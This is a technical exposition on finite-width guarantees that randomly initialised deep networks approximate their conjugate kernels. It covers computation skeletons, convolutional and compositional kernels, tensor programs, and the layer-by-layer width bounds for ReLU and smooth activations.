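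To see the difference, compare x = (1, 1, 1, 1) with (1, 1, −1, −1) and with (1, −1, 1, −1). Each agrees with x in two coordinates out of four, so the average product of matching coordinates is 0 for both. One fully connected ReLU layer therefore gives 0.318 for both, and adding a second gives 0.494.

The convolutional layer separates the two cases. For (1, 1, −1, −1), the averages in the three windows are 1, 0 and −1, and the ReLU's dual turns these into 1, 0.318 and 0. Their average is 0.439, which a fully connected node on top turns into 0.569. For (1, −1, 1, −1), every window has average 0, and the final value is 0.494. The first value is higher because the coordinates that agree are neighbours.

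Skeletons can also mix the two kinds of layer. Daniely and colleagues draw one in which the network aggregates its local results, processes each one again together with the aggregate, and then aggregates once more. In the example, this adds three nodes, each taking input from one window node and the fully connected node, and a new output node that takes input from those three.

| Skeleton, with ReLU throughout | Kernel of x and (1, 1, −1, −1) | Kernel of x and (1, −1, 1, −1) |
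|---|---|---|
| One fully connected layer | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Two fully connected layers | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| Convolutional, then fully connected | 0.569 | 0.494 |
| Mixed | 0.692 | 0.641 |

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also nearly fit this scheme. Liang and Tran-Bach show that for an activation with mean zero, such a layer turns ρ into (1 − s)·σ̂(ρ) + s·ρ, where s is the share of the signal that bypasses the activation. A skeleton reproduces the case s = 1/2 with an identity node whose inputs are the layer's output and the layer's input.

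### From a skeleton to a network

A skeleton becomes a network of width r when each non-input node is replaced with r neurons that share its activation. If an edge joins two nodes in the skeleton, every neuron of the first connects to every neuron of the second. The width r is the number of hidden neurons in a fully connected layer, or the number of channels (different features computed at each position) in a convolutional layer.

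The convolutional skeleton above has four nodes besides the inputs. With r = 1,000, it becomes a network of 4,000 hidden neurons, in which each top-layer neuron takes input from 3,000 others.

The initial weights are Gaussian, as before. With normalised activations, the variance of a weight between hidden neurons is one divided by the number of neurons that feed into the same neuron. This gives each incoming node an equal share, which is why the kernel recursion takes an average. If the activation is not normalised, one also divides the variance by the activation's mean square. For the plain ReLU, max(0, z), the mean square is 1/2, so the variance doubles. Daniely and colleagues note that common practice differs from this only by a small constant correction, and that omitting the correction matters least for the ReLU. Scaling the weights of a ReLU network only rescales its outputs, whereas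 with most other activations it changes the kernel itself, and the effect grows with depth.

### What a convolutional kernel makes cheap

The kernels of two skeletons on the same inputs can differ greatly in which functions have moderate norm. Daniely and colleagues compare a single fully connected ReLU layer with a convolutional layer followed by a fully connected one, on inputs of n binary coordinates. The convolutional windows have stride 1 and width q = (log n)^0.999, just below log n. They fix a norm bound of n^1.001 for both architectures.

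Within this bound, the fully connected kernel can express a single coordinate or a product of two coordinates, but no product of three or more. The reason is visible in the power series. The kernel is the sum of the terms bₖ(x·x′/n)ᵏ, where bₖ is the k-th coefficient of σ̂. When the k-th term is multiplied out, each product of k different coordinates receives a weight of only k!·bₖ/nᵏ. The norm of such a product is one over the square root of its weight, so it is about

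n^(k/2)/√(k!·bₖ).

For k = 2 this is of order n, and for k = 3 it is at least of order n^1.5, whatever the activation, because no bₖ exceeds 1. The same limit applies with more fully connected layers, because their combined kernel is still a power series in x·x′/n with non-negative coefficients that sum to 1.

With n = 100 and the ReLU, a single coordinate has norm 14, a product of two coordinates has norm 177, and a product of four has norm about 17,000. Products of three are not in the space unless the network has biases. For a function of norm M, the standard bound of (M/ε)² examples with ε = 0.1 gives about 20,000 examples for learning a single coordinate, 3 million for a product of two and 30 billion for a product of four.

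Within the same bound of n^1.001, the convolutional kernel can express any function with values ±1 that depends on q adjacent coordinates and does not change when all of them flip sign, as well as any sum of n such functions. Each window has only q coordinates, few enough that every such function of one window has a norm below n^0.001 for large enough n. The fully connected layer on top averages over about n windows, which multiplies the norm by about √n for a function of one window and by about n for a sum with one function from each window. The restriction on sign flips comes from the odd powers missing from the ReLU's dual.

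The exponents in this example are not accurate at practical sizes. With the ReLU, a product of two coordinates has norm 1.77n, which is below n^1.001 only if n exceeds 10²⁴⁸. But the effect is still large at ordinary sizes. With n = 100 and windows of four coordinates, the product of four adjacent coordinates has a norm of at most about 290 in the convolutional kernel. In the fully connected kernel its norm is about 17,000, and it would be at least about 2,000 with any other activation. Switching from the fully connected kernel to the convolutional one reduces the number of examples from 30 billion to about 8 million. There is no such reduction for a product of four coordinates scattered across the input.

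Daniely and colleagues see this as a partial explanation of why convolutional networks do better at vision. A large enough fully connected depth-two network can represent the same functions, so representational power alone does not distinguish the two architectures, but the norm does if the functions that matter in vision are built from local pieces.

### Deep kernels before 2016

In *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), Cho and Saul derived the duals of the step and the ReLU as the first two members of a family they called arc-cosine kernels, and iterated them layer by layer. They tested these kernels in support vector machines on two sets of small images designed to favour deep networks. On one set, where the task is to decide whether a white region is convex, their kernels' error rates ranged from 17.15 to 20.51 per cent. The best earlier results were 18.63 per cent for a deep belief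 network and 19.13 per cent for a Gaussian kernel. The multilayer kernels worked well only when the upper layers used the ReLU version, and Cho and Saul had no formal explanation for this.

However, they link the kernel to a one-layer network only in the limit of infinitely many neurons. For several layers, they argue "intuitively" that if the base kernel mimics one layer, the iterated kernel should mimic many.

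Hazan and Jaakkola (2015), in *Steps Toward Deep Kernel Methods from Infinite Neural Networks*, start from infinite width. Each neuron in their second layer receives input from infinitely many neurons, so its weights form a function instead of a list, and they draw this function from a Gaussian process. They again obtain the expected product of two activations at correlated normal variables. But the weights on similar first-layer neurons may be correlated, which ordinary random initialisation does not allow. Their method computes with infinite networks and does not establish how wide a finite network must be to approximate one.

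In *Convolutional Kernel Networks*, Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues (2014) defined a multilayer kernel that compares image patches at nearby positions, and built finite networks to approximate it using convolutions, a nonlinearity and pooling. Except in very low dimensions, they fitted the filters to pairs of training patches so that the network would reproduce the kernel values, because sampling works poorly for high-dimensional patches. Their networks performed well with few parameters, but because the filters were learned, this does not show that a randomly initialised network is close to its kernel.

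Daniely and colleagues proved the missing finite-width guarantee for every skeleton whose activations are either ReLU or bounded functions with bounded first and second derivatives.

### What skeletons leave out

Their open problems include max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs), "recursive" components, dropout and batch normalisation. None of these is a node that applies a fixed activation to a weighted sum with fresh random weights.

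The paper's networks draw separate weights for each window, whereas a real convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position. The paper describes the extension to shared weights as straightforward and omits it for simplicity. The extension does seem straightforward for the skeletons it discusses. The channels are still independent of each other, so averages over channels still concentrate. If the next layer has independent weights for different positions, it only compares x and x′ at the same position, so the kernel does not change.

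Average pooling is harder to handle because it gives all positions the same weight, so the kernel also includes comparisons between a patch of x at one position and a patch of x′ at another. With shared filters, these cross terms depend on how similar the two patches are, and the skeleton's recursion does not track them. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of recursion to networks of arbitrary topology, with related limits. Its theory requires filters that start with nonzero weights only at the centre. It also requires substitutes for the usual pooling layers, although these did not matter in practice. The paper uses the recursion to adjust each activation so that the kernel of the whole network keeps a good shape. Very deep image classifiers designed this way, without normalisation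 layers, trained about as fast as standard ones, with slightly worse accuracy on new images.

### Tensor programs

Recurrent networks pose a more basic difficulty because they apply the same weight matrix W at every step of a sequence. In the argument for stacking layers, the weights of each new layer are independent of everything below it. In a recurrent network, the state at one step already depends on W, so once the state is known, W no longer has its original Gaussian distribution.

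*Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) solved this along with many other cases. It describes a network as a short program, rather than a graph, that operates on long vectors with one entry per neuron. The program can multiply a vector by a random Gaussian matrix W, add vectors, and apply a function entry by entry to one or more vectors. It can use the same matrix any number of times. To handle this reuse, the proof conditions on the products with W that the program has already computed. Multiplying W by a new vector then gives a known combination of the earlier products plus a part that is still random and Gaussian.

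The kernel recursion still applies, with one change. Two vectors that come from the same matrix have a covariance given by an expected product, as in the dual activation, while vectors that come from different matrices have covariance zero. A recurrent network therefore requires tracking the covariance for every pair of time steps. Yang's example compares a seven-word sentence with a nine-word one, so the kernel is a 16-by-16 table.

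Most of what the 2016 paper left out fits this language. Max-pooling applies a function entry by entry, taking the largest entry across several vectors. Batch normalisation does too, rescaling each neuron's output by its mean and spread over a batch of inputs. With batch normalisation, however, the similarity of two inputs depends on the rest of the batch, so it is no longer a kernel of those two inputs alone. Attention and layer normalisation need an extended language, in which a function may depend on averages over all the neurons. These averages converge to constants as the width grows, so the function is fixed in the limit. Yang does not list dropout among the components. The conditions on activations are also much weaker than those of Daniely and colleagues. An activation need not be smooth or bounded, as long as it grows more slowly than exponentials of z².

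Yang proves that as the width goes to infinity, the empirical kernel converges to its limiting value with probability 1, but his theorem does not give a width sufficient for a given accuracy. His simulations suggest that reasonable widths are enough. He drew 100 random networks at each width from 32 to 8,192, for two kinds of recurrent network, a transformer and a network with batch normalisation. In every case, the distance between the empirical kernel and its limit fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the width, as it does at depth two.

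Later versions of the framework cover training as well as initialisation. As *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) summarises them, if a program of this kind can express a network's forward pass, it can also express the gradient computation and any fixed number of training steps.

Explicit error bounds at this level of generality are recent. In *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026) prove that the error is at most of order one over the square root of the width, including for the kinds of weight sharing found in recurrent networks and transformers. They measure the error in Wasserstein distance, which compares the distribution of a finite network's outputs, over all random draws of its weights, with the limiting Gaussian distribution. Training only the last layer instead requires the kernel from a single draw of the weights to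 be accurate with high probability.

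## Why the proof fails at a second random layer

The depth-two proof requires the terms of an average to be independent and to have the conjugate kernel as their mean. In a second hidden layer, the terms are not independent, and at finite width their mean differs slightly from the kernel. The lengths of the hidden vectors, the tails of the activations and the covering argument also cause problems. Other methods of approximating a composed kernel avoid these problems, but they don't use the kind of network that people train.

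### Two layers with a quadratic activation

A small calculation shows most of what goes wrong. Take a network with two hidden layers, both with the activation σ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, and two inputs of length 1 with inner product ρ. The first layer has r neurons, and only three numbers from it matter here:

- a, the first layer's empirical kernel of x with itself;
- c, the same for x′;
- b, the first layer's empirical kernel of x and x′.

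As r grows, these approach 1, 1 and ρ². Given the first layer, a second-layer neuron's weighted sums for x and x′ are jointly normal with variances a and c and covariance b. Multiplying out, the expected product of the neuron's two outputs is

b² + (a − 1)(c − 1)/2.

At infinite width this equals ρ⁴, the conjugate kernel of the whole network.

When the inputs are perpendicular, the target is 0. With r = 100, b typically differs from 0 by about 0.1, while a and c typically differ from 1 by about 0.37. For a typical draw, such as a = c = 1.3 and b = 0.1, the expected product is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055.

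### All the neurons share one first layer

Given this first layer, the second-layer neurons are independent because each has its own weights. The empirical kernel averages over these neurons, so it converges as the second layer gets wider, but to 0.055 instead of 0. With another first layer, where a = 1.3, c = 0.7 and b = 0.1, it would converge to −0.035.

The same happens in general. Daniely and colleagues note in their 2016 proof that a layer's empirical kernel is an average of independent terms only when the layers below are held fixed. The mean of those terms depends on the empirical kernel one layer down, which is itself random, so the average concentrates around a random kernel. Without conditioning on the first layer, the expected value of exp(t·S) no longer splits into a product, and the exponential bound of the depth-two proof no longer follows.

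The variance of the second layer's empirical kernel has two parts. One comes from the second layer's weights and shrinks as that layer gets wider. The other is the variance of b² + (a − 1)(c − 1)/2 over draws of the first layer, and does not depend on the second layer's width. For perpendicular inputs and r = 100, this part is about 0.0055, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.07. Once the second layer has a few hundred neurons, most of the error comes from the first layer.

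Grzejdziak (2023), in *Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Networks*, points out that Kaiming He and colleagues overlooked this dependence in 2015 when they derived the standard initialisation for ReLU networks. They assumed that the neurons in a layer stay independent throughout the network, but the neurons are only uncorrelated. If a is large, all the second-layer sums for x tend to be large in size together, though their signs are unrelated. The mistake did not affect He and colleagues' main result, because keeping the variance constant from layer to layer requires only that the neurons be uncorrelated.

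### The dual activation can enlarge the error and shift the mean

An error in the first layer's kernel passes through the second layer's dual activation. For the quadratic activation the dual is ρ², which has slope 2ρ, so errors near ρ = 1 almost double. Suppose x·x′ = 0.9. The first layer should give 0.81 and the second 0.656. If the first layer gives 0.86 instead, an error of 0.05, the second gives about 0.74, an error of about 0.083. The error grows this way even if the second layer has infinitely many neurons and there is no error in the lengths.

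How much this matters depends on the activation. The slope of the ReLU's dual is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which never exceeds 1, so the ReLU does not enlarge errors in the correlation. For smooth bounded activations, Daniely and colleagues prove only that the error grows by a factor of at most 2C² per layer, where C bounds the normalised activation and its derivatives. Since C is at least 1, this limit on the growth factor is at least 2.

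The dual activation also shifts the mean of the second layer's kernel. In the example with perpendicular inputs, b has mean 0, but b² has mean 1/r, and the term with a and c averages to 0. The kernel's expected value is therefore 1/r, or 0.01 at width 100, when it should be 0. Averaging the kernels of many separately drawn networks would not remove this error, as it would at depth two, where the empirical kernel is right on average at every width.

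The shift arises because the dual activation is curved. To a first approximation, the shift equals half the curvature times the variance of b, plus a similar term from the lengths. It is of order 1/r, whereas random errors are usually of order 1/√r, so it is rarely the larger of the two. But Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the distance from the mean, so a proof must account separately for the distance between the mean and the target.

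### The lengths drift away from 1

At depth two, the inputs are assumed to have length 1, so the dual activation depends only on their correlation. The vector of first-layer outputs, suitably scaled, has squared length a, which equals 1 only on average. For a ReLU layer of width 100, a typically differs from 1 by about 0.22. In the quadratic example, deviations in length account for 0.045 of the total error of 0.055.

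The proof therefore needs a dual activation for unequal lengths, which depends on a, b and c. This extension is simple for the ReLU because scaling an input scales the output by the same factor, so the expected product is √(ac)·σ̂(b/√(ac)). For other activations, a change of length can alter the shape of the function, as the term (a − 1)(c − 1)/2 shows. Daniely and colleagues require the extended function to change at a limited rate, and the averages to concentrate, for every a and c within some distance γ of 1. They then have to control three averages instead of the one in the depth-two proof, because errors in k(x, x) and k(x′, x′) now affect the next layer's value of k(x, x′).

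### The tails grow heavier

Bounded activations keep the products within fixed limits at every layer. The ReLU is unbounded, so the depth-two proof for it relies on very large products being rare. The chance that a first-layer neuron's squared output exceeds s falls exponentially as s grows.

A second-layer neuron's squared output is at most a constant times *a*·g², where g is a standard normal variable. Because *a* and g² can both be large at once, the chance that the squared output exceeds s falls exponentially only in √s. When S comes from the kernel of an input with itself, this slow decay makes the expected value of exp(t·S) infinite for every t > 0, so the exponential argument gives no bound, however wide the layers are.

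Tails continue to grow heavier in later layers. Grzejdziak measures this by the kurtosis, the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a normal variable. The thesis gives an exact recursion for the kurtosis and the covariance between the squares of two neurons' sums. With Gaussian weights and the ReLU, each layer of width r multiplies the kurtosis by 1 + 5/r. At width 100, the kurtosis rises from 3 in the first hidden layer to 4.9 ten layers later and 34 fifty layers later. At width 1,000, it rises to 3.15 after ten layers and 3.85 after fifty.

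At any bounded width, the kurtosis grows without limit as layers are added. Grzejdziak concludes that a deep enough network maps almost every input close to zero, while rare huge outputs keep the theoretical variance constant. But this happens in the limit of infinite depth. A kernel guarantee applies to a fixed depth as the width grows, and the effect fades in that setting.

The tails are heavier because a varies. Given a first layer with a close to 1, the second layer's sums are exactly normal and its products have much the same tails as at depth two. So for the ReLU, conditioning on the layers below deals with both the tails and the dependence, provided that the lengths don't vary much.

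### Nearby inputs can move apart

To cover a whole region of inputs, the depth-two proof bounds the error at finitely many points and how fast it can change between them. In a deeper network, the error depends on a random map with several layers. The usual bound on this map's Lipschitz constant, the most it can stretch a difference between inputs, is the product of the largest stretch in each layer. A square Gaussian matrix whose weights have variance one over the width stretches some vector by a factor of nearly 2, so with an activation of slope at most 1, the bound is about 2 to the power of the number of such matrices, or about 1,000 for ten matrices.

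This is pessimistic, because the directions that one matrix stretches most are usually not the ones that the next matrix stretches most. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber, 2026) proves a bound on the slope that does not grow with depth. For sufficiently wide tanh networks, the bound holds with high probability simultaneously at every input in the unit cube. The proof relies on each weight matrix being independent of the layers before it. In the directions that matter, each of the L hidden layers then contributes a factor of about 1 + 1/L instead of 2, and the product of L such factors stays below e, about 2.7.

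They require a width of order L³n², up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the number of inputs. For ten hidden layers and 100 inputs, this is ten million multiplied by an unspecified constant.

This difficulty seems the least serious of them all, because the cruder bound would not ruin a covering argument. The slope affects the number of balls, and the width depends on the logarithm of that number, so a slope that grows exponentially with depth adds only a linear term to the width. A proof that only needs the kernel to be accurate on a finite sample of inputs can also do without a covering.

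### Fresh inner features for each outer one

The obvious way to restore independence is to give every second-layer neuron its own first layer. With 1,000 second-layer neurons and 1,000 neurons in each of these first layers, the network needs a million first-layer neurons. Adding a third hidden layer in the same way raises that to a billion.

Giving each neuron a private first layer also leaves the mean unchanged. In the quadratic example with perpendicular inputs, private first layers of width 100 would make the average converge to 0.01, because b² has mean 0.01 whether or not the neurons share b.

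Kar and Karnick get the mean right by multiplying independent estimates instead of applying a nonlinear function to one. If b₁ and b₂ are independent unbiased estimates of k, then b₁b₂ has mean k², whereas b₁² has mean k² plus the variance of b₁. Their composed kernels have the form f(K(x, x′)), where K is any kernel and f has a power series with non-negative coefficients. For each outer feature, the algorithm draws a power N by coin tosses, as in their single-layer construction, then draws N fresh features of K, multiplies them and rescales the product. The outer features are independent, and the product of each one's values at x and x′ has mean exactly f(K(x, x′)), so the depth-two proof applies again.

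Since N is 1 on average, few fresh draws are needed. But the rescaling enlarges the range of the features at every level, which increases the number of features required. Take f(t) = e^(t − 1), the dual of the exponential activation, and inputs whose coordinates have absolute values that add up to at most 1. For an error of 0.1 on one pair of inputs, with a failure probability of 1 per cent, Kar and Karnick's inequality requires about 125,000 features at one level and about 6 trillion when f is composed with itself.

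Almost all of this increase comes from Kar and Karnick's crude bound on the range. If the bound uses only the largest term of the series, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,300 features at one level and 10,800 at two. However, they need bounded inner features, which excludes ReLU neurons with Gaussian weights.

### Sampling a composed kernel directly

Daniely, Frostig and colleagues (2017), in *Random Features for Compositional Kernels*, extended the idea to every computation skeleton. Their algorithm draws a feature recursively, starting at the output node:

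- Treat the coefficients of the node's normalised dual activation as probabilities and draw a power N.
- N times over, pick one of the node's incoming nodes at random and draw a feature for it in the same way.
- Multiply the N results. If N is 0, the feature is the constant 1.
- At an input node, use a simple base feature. For a coordinate that is +1 or −1, this is the coordinate itself.

With two fully connected ReLU layers and inputs made of such signs, a feature is either a constant or a product of a few randomly chosen coordinates. About 49 per cent of draws give the constant. Merging duplicates leaves room for more distinct features.

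The base features here are at most 1 in absolute value, so their products are too, and Hoeffding's inequality applies with B = 1. About 1,060 features are enough for the usual accuracy of 0.1 on one pair, whether the network has two layers or twenty.

The method works less well if the coordinates are vectors. For unit vectors in d dimensions, with d at least 3, Daniely and colleagues prove that no random features for the ordinary inner product can have a bound below √(d/2). In eight dimensions this limit is 2, so a product of five base features can reach 32. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about a million times as many features, because the number required grows with the fourth power of the bound. Daniely and colleagues suggest using a different base kernel, such as the Gaussian, for these inputs.

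The average number of base features in a product can also grow with depth. Each layer multiplies this number by the slope of the dual activation at 1. For the ReLU and the exponential activation this slope is 1, so a product contains one base feature on average at any depth. For the quadratic activation the slope is 2, so the number doubles with each layer.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In every comparison, it approximated a Gaussian kernel more closely than Rahimi and Recht's cosine features did, and it approximated a deeper kernel, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, more closely than a hybrid of the two methods did.

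They then trained linear classifiers on a million features and compared them with ordinary networks of the same architecture, with all layers trained. Across nine convolutional architectures, the networks were 3.3 to 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The best network reached 77.1 per cent, against 72.9 for its kernel. With a fully connected architecture, the kernel did better, at 60.0 per cent against 55.1. The kernels ranked the two best and the three worst architectures in the same order as the networks did.

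These experiments test the kernel but don't show how closely a random deep network approximates it. Each sampled feature is a product of a few base features, with no intermediate neurons and no layer shared with other features. Daniely and colleagues describe the random network as "an alternative random feature map" for the same kernel.

### Exact inner layers

Another option is to leave out the inner randomness. Tian (2025), in *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models*, computes the inner kernels as exact integrals and samples only the outermost layer. With the ReLU, a second-layer feature has the form

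max(0, K(a, x) + b),

where K is the exact first-layer kernel, a is a random point in the input space and b is a random constant. The features are independent, and the mean squared error falls in proportion to one over their number, as at depth two.

However, one must then evaluate the inner integral for every random point and every input. This takes little computation if the kernel has a simple formula, but not every distribution of weights leads to one. Without such a formula, one would have to approximate the integral, for instance by sampling, which brings back the errors of a finite first layer.

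Tian also constructs functions for which the two-layer version appears to need fewer samples than the one-layer version, by an arbitrarily large factor. The argument for the one-layer version is weaker than the theorem suggests. It finds how many samples are needed to make an upper bound on the sampling error small, which does not rule out that fewer samples would make the error itself small.

Tian notes that the construction differs from a conventional multilayer network because it trains only the outermost weights. A more important difference for concentration is that the inner layer is in effect infinitely wide, so the errors that a finite first layer passes on to the second cannot occur.

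### What random features were for

Another, less technical reason the finite-width guarantees stopped at depth two for so long may be that people who worked on random features wanted faster kernel machines and had little use for deep random networks. Kar and Karnick complain of a "Curse of Support", meaning that a support vector machine has to compare each new input with many of its training examples, and their number grows with the training set. On Covertype, a dataset with 581,000 examples, classifying the test set took 1,654 seconds with an exact polynomial kernel and 237 seconds with 1,000 random features, while accuracy fell only from 77.4 to 77.0 per cent. Daniely and colleagues likewise begin their paper on direct sampling with the burden of storing or recomputing kernel values.

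A second random layer is a poor choice for this purpose. With two hidden layers of width 1,000, producing 1,000 features takes a million multiplications per input, while a directly sampled ReLU feature uses one coordinate on average. If the layers are fully connected, the second is also unnecessary because, as Daniely and colleagues observe in the 2016 paper, a single layer with dual activation σ̂₂(σ̂₁(ρ)) has the same kernel as two layers with duals σ̂₁ and σ̂₂.

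None of these authors gives this reason for the gap, so it is an interpretation. It fits the 2016 proof, which relies mostly on standard tools, such as Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, that Rahimi and Recht were already using in 2007. The technical problems are real, but most become manageable when one treats the layers one at a time. Doing so was worthwhile mainly for someone who wanted to explain why deep networks can be trained, as Daniely and colleagues did.

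## The layer-by-layer proof and the width it needs

Daniely and colleagues work through the network from the input upwards. At each layer they fix all the weights below it, which makes the neurons of that layer independent again, and apply the depth-two argument to that layer alone. That argument does not cover errors passed up from the layers below, so they also bound how much each layer can enlarge those errors, then add up the errors across layers. The required width grows exponentially with depth for smooth bounded activations, but only quadratically for the ReLU.

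### Two constants for each activation

As before, let a, b and c be the values of the empirical kernel in the layer below at (x, x), (x, x′) and (x′, x′). Let σ̄(a, b, c) be the expected value of σ(X)σ(Y) when X and Y are jointly normal with variances a and c and covariance b. The dual activation is the special case σ̂(ρ) = σ̄(1, ρ, 1).

The 2016 paper calls a normalised activation "decent" if it meets two conditions whenever a and c lie within some distance γ of 1:

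- Draw r independent pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xᵣ, Yᵣ) from this distribution. The average of the products σ(Xᵢ)σ(Yᵢ) misses σ̄(a, b, c) by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−rt²/(2α²)).
- If a, b and c each change by at most t, then σ̄(a, b, c) changes by at most βt.

The constant α measures how slowly averages settle down, and for bounded products it is the B of Hoeffding's inequality. The constant β limits how much a layer can enlarge an error. (It has nothing to do with the share of variance due to biases, for which the same letter stood earlier.)

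An activation can satisfy one condition and fail the other. For the quadratic activation (z² − 1)/√2, the formula b² + (a − 1)(c − 1)/2 gives a β only slightly above 2 when γ is small. But no α satisfies the other condition, because the squared activation contains the fourth power of a normal variable, and a single huge value can distort the average too often. The theorem therefore does not cover this network, though the network is still useful for illustration.

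### The induction

Take a fully connected network first. At infinite width, each layer has a kernel value of 1 for x with itself, 1 for x′ with itself, and some value for x with x′. Let Eₗ be the largest of the three errors that the actual network makes at layer l. The inputs are exact, so E₀ = 0. Each further layer then takes four steps:

- Fix all the weights below layer l. The numbers a, b and c from layer l − 1 are now constants, and the neurons in layer l have pairs of weighted sums that are independent draws from the distribution above.
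- Apply the concentration condition. With high probability, the new layer's empirical kernel is within t of σ̄(a, b, c), and the same holds for the two kernels of an input with itself.
- Compare σ̄(a, b, c) with its infinite-width value. Since a, b and c are off by at most Eₗ₋₁, the difference is at most β·Eₗ₋₁.
- Add the two errors, which gives Eₗ ≤ t + β·Eₗ₋₁.

The third step handles the shift in the mean that curved dual activations cause. The average concentrates around the wrong value, but β limits how far off it can be, and the proof does not need separate treatments for systematic and random errors.

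Applying the inequality repeatedly gives E₁ ≤ t, E₂ ≤ t(1 + β), and after L layers

E_L ≤ t·B_L, where B_L = 1 + β + β² + … + βᴸ⁻¹.

For a final error of ε, each layer may therefore add new error of t = ε/B_L. With three hidden layers, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, B₃ is 7 and each layer may add 0.0143. The total error is at most 0.0143 after one layer, 0.0429 after two and 0.1 after three. These limits also apply to the lengths, so a and c always stay within ε of 1, and requiring ε ≤ γ is enough.

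A layer fails if any of its averages strays by more than t, and a union bound limits the probability of this. The 2016 proof applies the union bound to four averages, the entries of a two-by-two table in which b appears twice, so the probability is at most 8·exp(−rt²/(2α²)). This holds for every choice of the lower weights that keeps the earlier errors within their limits, so it also holds when those weights are random, given that the earlier layers have succeeded. Allowing each layer a failure probability of δ/L and solving for r gives the width.

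A general computation skeleton changes little. A node receives the average of the kernels at its incoming nodes, and averaging numbers that are each off by at most e gives a number that is off by at most e. The argument can therefore go through the nodes in order of depth, with a failure probability of δ/|S| for each, where |S| is the number of nodes other than inputs. The result is the general form of the theorem. For a fixed pair of inputs, the empirical kernel is within ε of the conjugate kernel with probability at least 1 − δ if every node has at least

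r = 2α²·B_L²·ln(8|S|/δ)/ε²

neurons, where L is the length of the longest path from an input to the output node of the skeleton. The input dimension does not appear, and the wiring matters only through L and the logarithm of |S|. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers has |S| = 10. A convolutional skeleton with ten layers of 32 × 32 nodes has |S| = 10,240, and for δ = 0.01 this raises the required width by a factor of only 1.8.

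### Where depth two ends

For a single hidden layer, B₁ = 1 and β drops out, so the formula becomes the Hoeffding bound for depth two with an 8 in the logarithm instead of a 2. The 8 appears because the proof also controls the lengths. For α = 1, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the formula gives about 1,340 neurons, compared with 1,060 from the original Hoeffding bound.

At L = 2 the sum becomes 1 + β. This is the first network in which a random layer receives random inputs, and the first for which the proof depends on how errors in the input to σ̄ affect its output. In this theorem, deeper networks differ from depth two only through the constant β and a slightly larger logarithm, and the dependence on ε is the same at any depth.

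### Smooth bounded activations

Suppose that a normalised activation and its first two derivatives never exceed C in absolute value. The products σ(X)σ(Y) then lie between −C² and C², so Hoeffding's inequality gives α = C². For β, one needs the slopes of σ̄. Integration by parts against the normal density gives

- the expected value of σ′(X)σ′(Y) as the slope in b;
- half the expected value of σ″(X)σ(Y) as the slope in a;
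- half the expected value of σ(X)σ″(Y) as the slope in c.

These are at most C², C²/2 and C²/2, which add up to β = 2C².

This calculation uses the second derivative, but the formal definition in the 2016 paper bounds only σ and σ′, and requires only that σ″ exist and be continuous. This looks like an oversight, since the text just before the definition mentions bounded second derivatives. Daniely's 2017 paper lists all three bounds, and Martens and colleagues add the missing one when they restate the theorem. The omission matters little, because another integration by parts replaces σ″ with σ′ and a factor of X. For lengths close to 1, this gives a β of about 2.8C² without any bound on σ″.

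With α = C² and β = 2C², the width grows roughly like (4C⁴)ᴸ. Daniely and colleagues round this up in their published corollary, which requires

r ≥ (4C⁴)ᴸ⁺¹·ln(8|S|/δ)/ε².

Martens and colleagues give the exponent as L, as does *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022), a paper on training very deep plain networks. The resulting smaller width is enough for the proof when C² is at least about 1.7. When C is closer to 1, that width can be too small, but by less than a factor of 2.

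A normalised activation has mean square 1, so C is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if |σ| is 1 everywhere. A continuous activation with this property must be constant, so α = 1, β = 2 is a limiting case that no useful network reaches. Normalised tanh has C = 1.59, which gives α = 2.54 and β = 5.07. For the usual accuracy of 0.1 and failure probability of 1 per cent, the general theorem then requires about 350,000 neurons per layer for two hidden layers and about 90 quadrillion per layer for ten.

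Part of this comes from the crude bound on β. Computing the three slopes for tanh directly, at lengths of 1, gives a total of at most 1.89. If that value held over the whole range of lengths, ten layers would need about 5 billion neurons each. This is far fewer, but the width still grows exponentially with depth, because B_L grows like βᴸ for any β above 1.

Daniely and colleagues note that the bound is polynomial if the activation is fixed and the depth is logarithmic. With log₂ n hidden layers, (4C⁴)ᴸ is a power of n. The exponent is about 4.7 for tanh with the crude constants, and at least 2 for any bounded activation.

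### Why the ReLU needs less

The ReLU is neither bounded nor differentiable at zero, so it needs a separate argument. This starts from the ReLU's formula for unequal lengths:

σ̄(a, b, c) = √(ac)·σ̂(ρ), where ρ = b/√(ac).

The slope in b is σ̂′(ρ) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. When a and c are both 1, the slopes in a and c add up to σ̂(ρ) − ρσ̂′(ρ), which simplifies to √(1 − ρ²)/π. The total is

1 − arccos(ρ)/π + √(1 − ρ²)/π.

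This rises steadily from 0 at ρ = −1 to 0.82 at ρ = 0, 0.94 at ρ = 0.5 and exactly 1 at ρ = 1. So an infinitely wide ReLU layer does not enlarge small errors when the lengths are correct.

If a and c differ, the term √(1 − ρ²)/π gains a factor of (a + c)/(2√(ac)), the ratio of their arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. This ratio is 1 when a = c and has zero slope there, so small differences in length hardly matter. Daniely and colleagues conclude that β is 1 + o(γ), meaning that the excess over 1 shrinks faster than γ does. They then take γ equal to ε and require ε to be at most about 1/L, which keeps βᴸ below a constant. Each of the L terms in B_L is then at most a constant, so B_L is of order L and the width is of order

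L²·ln(|S|/δ)/ε².

The condition on ε is stricter than the argument needs. Maximising the total slope exactly, over all ρ and all lengths within γ of 1, gives

β = 1 + (γ/√(1 − γ²) − arcsin γ)/π.

The exact β is 1.0001 for γ = 0.1 and 1.017 for γ = 0.5. For a network with 100 hidden layers, the published condition allows errors only up to about 0.01. But with ε = γ = 0.1, the exact β gives B₁₀₀ = 100.5, hardly more than the 100 for β = 1.

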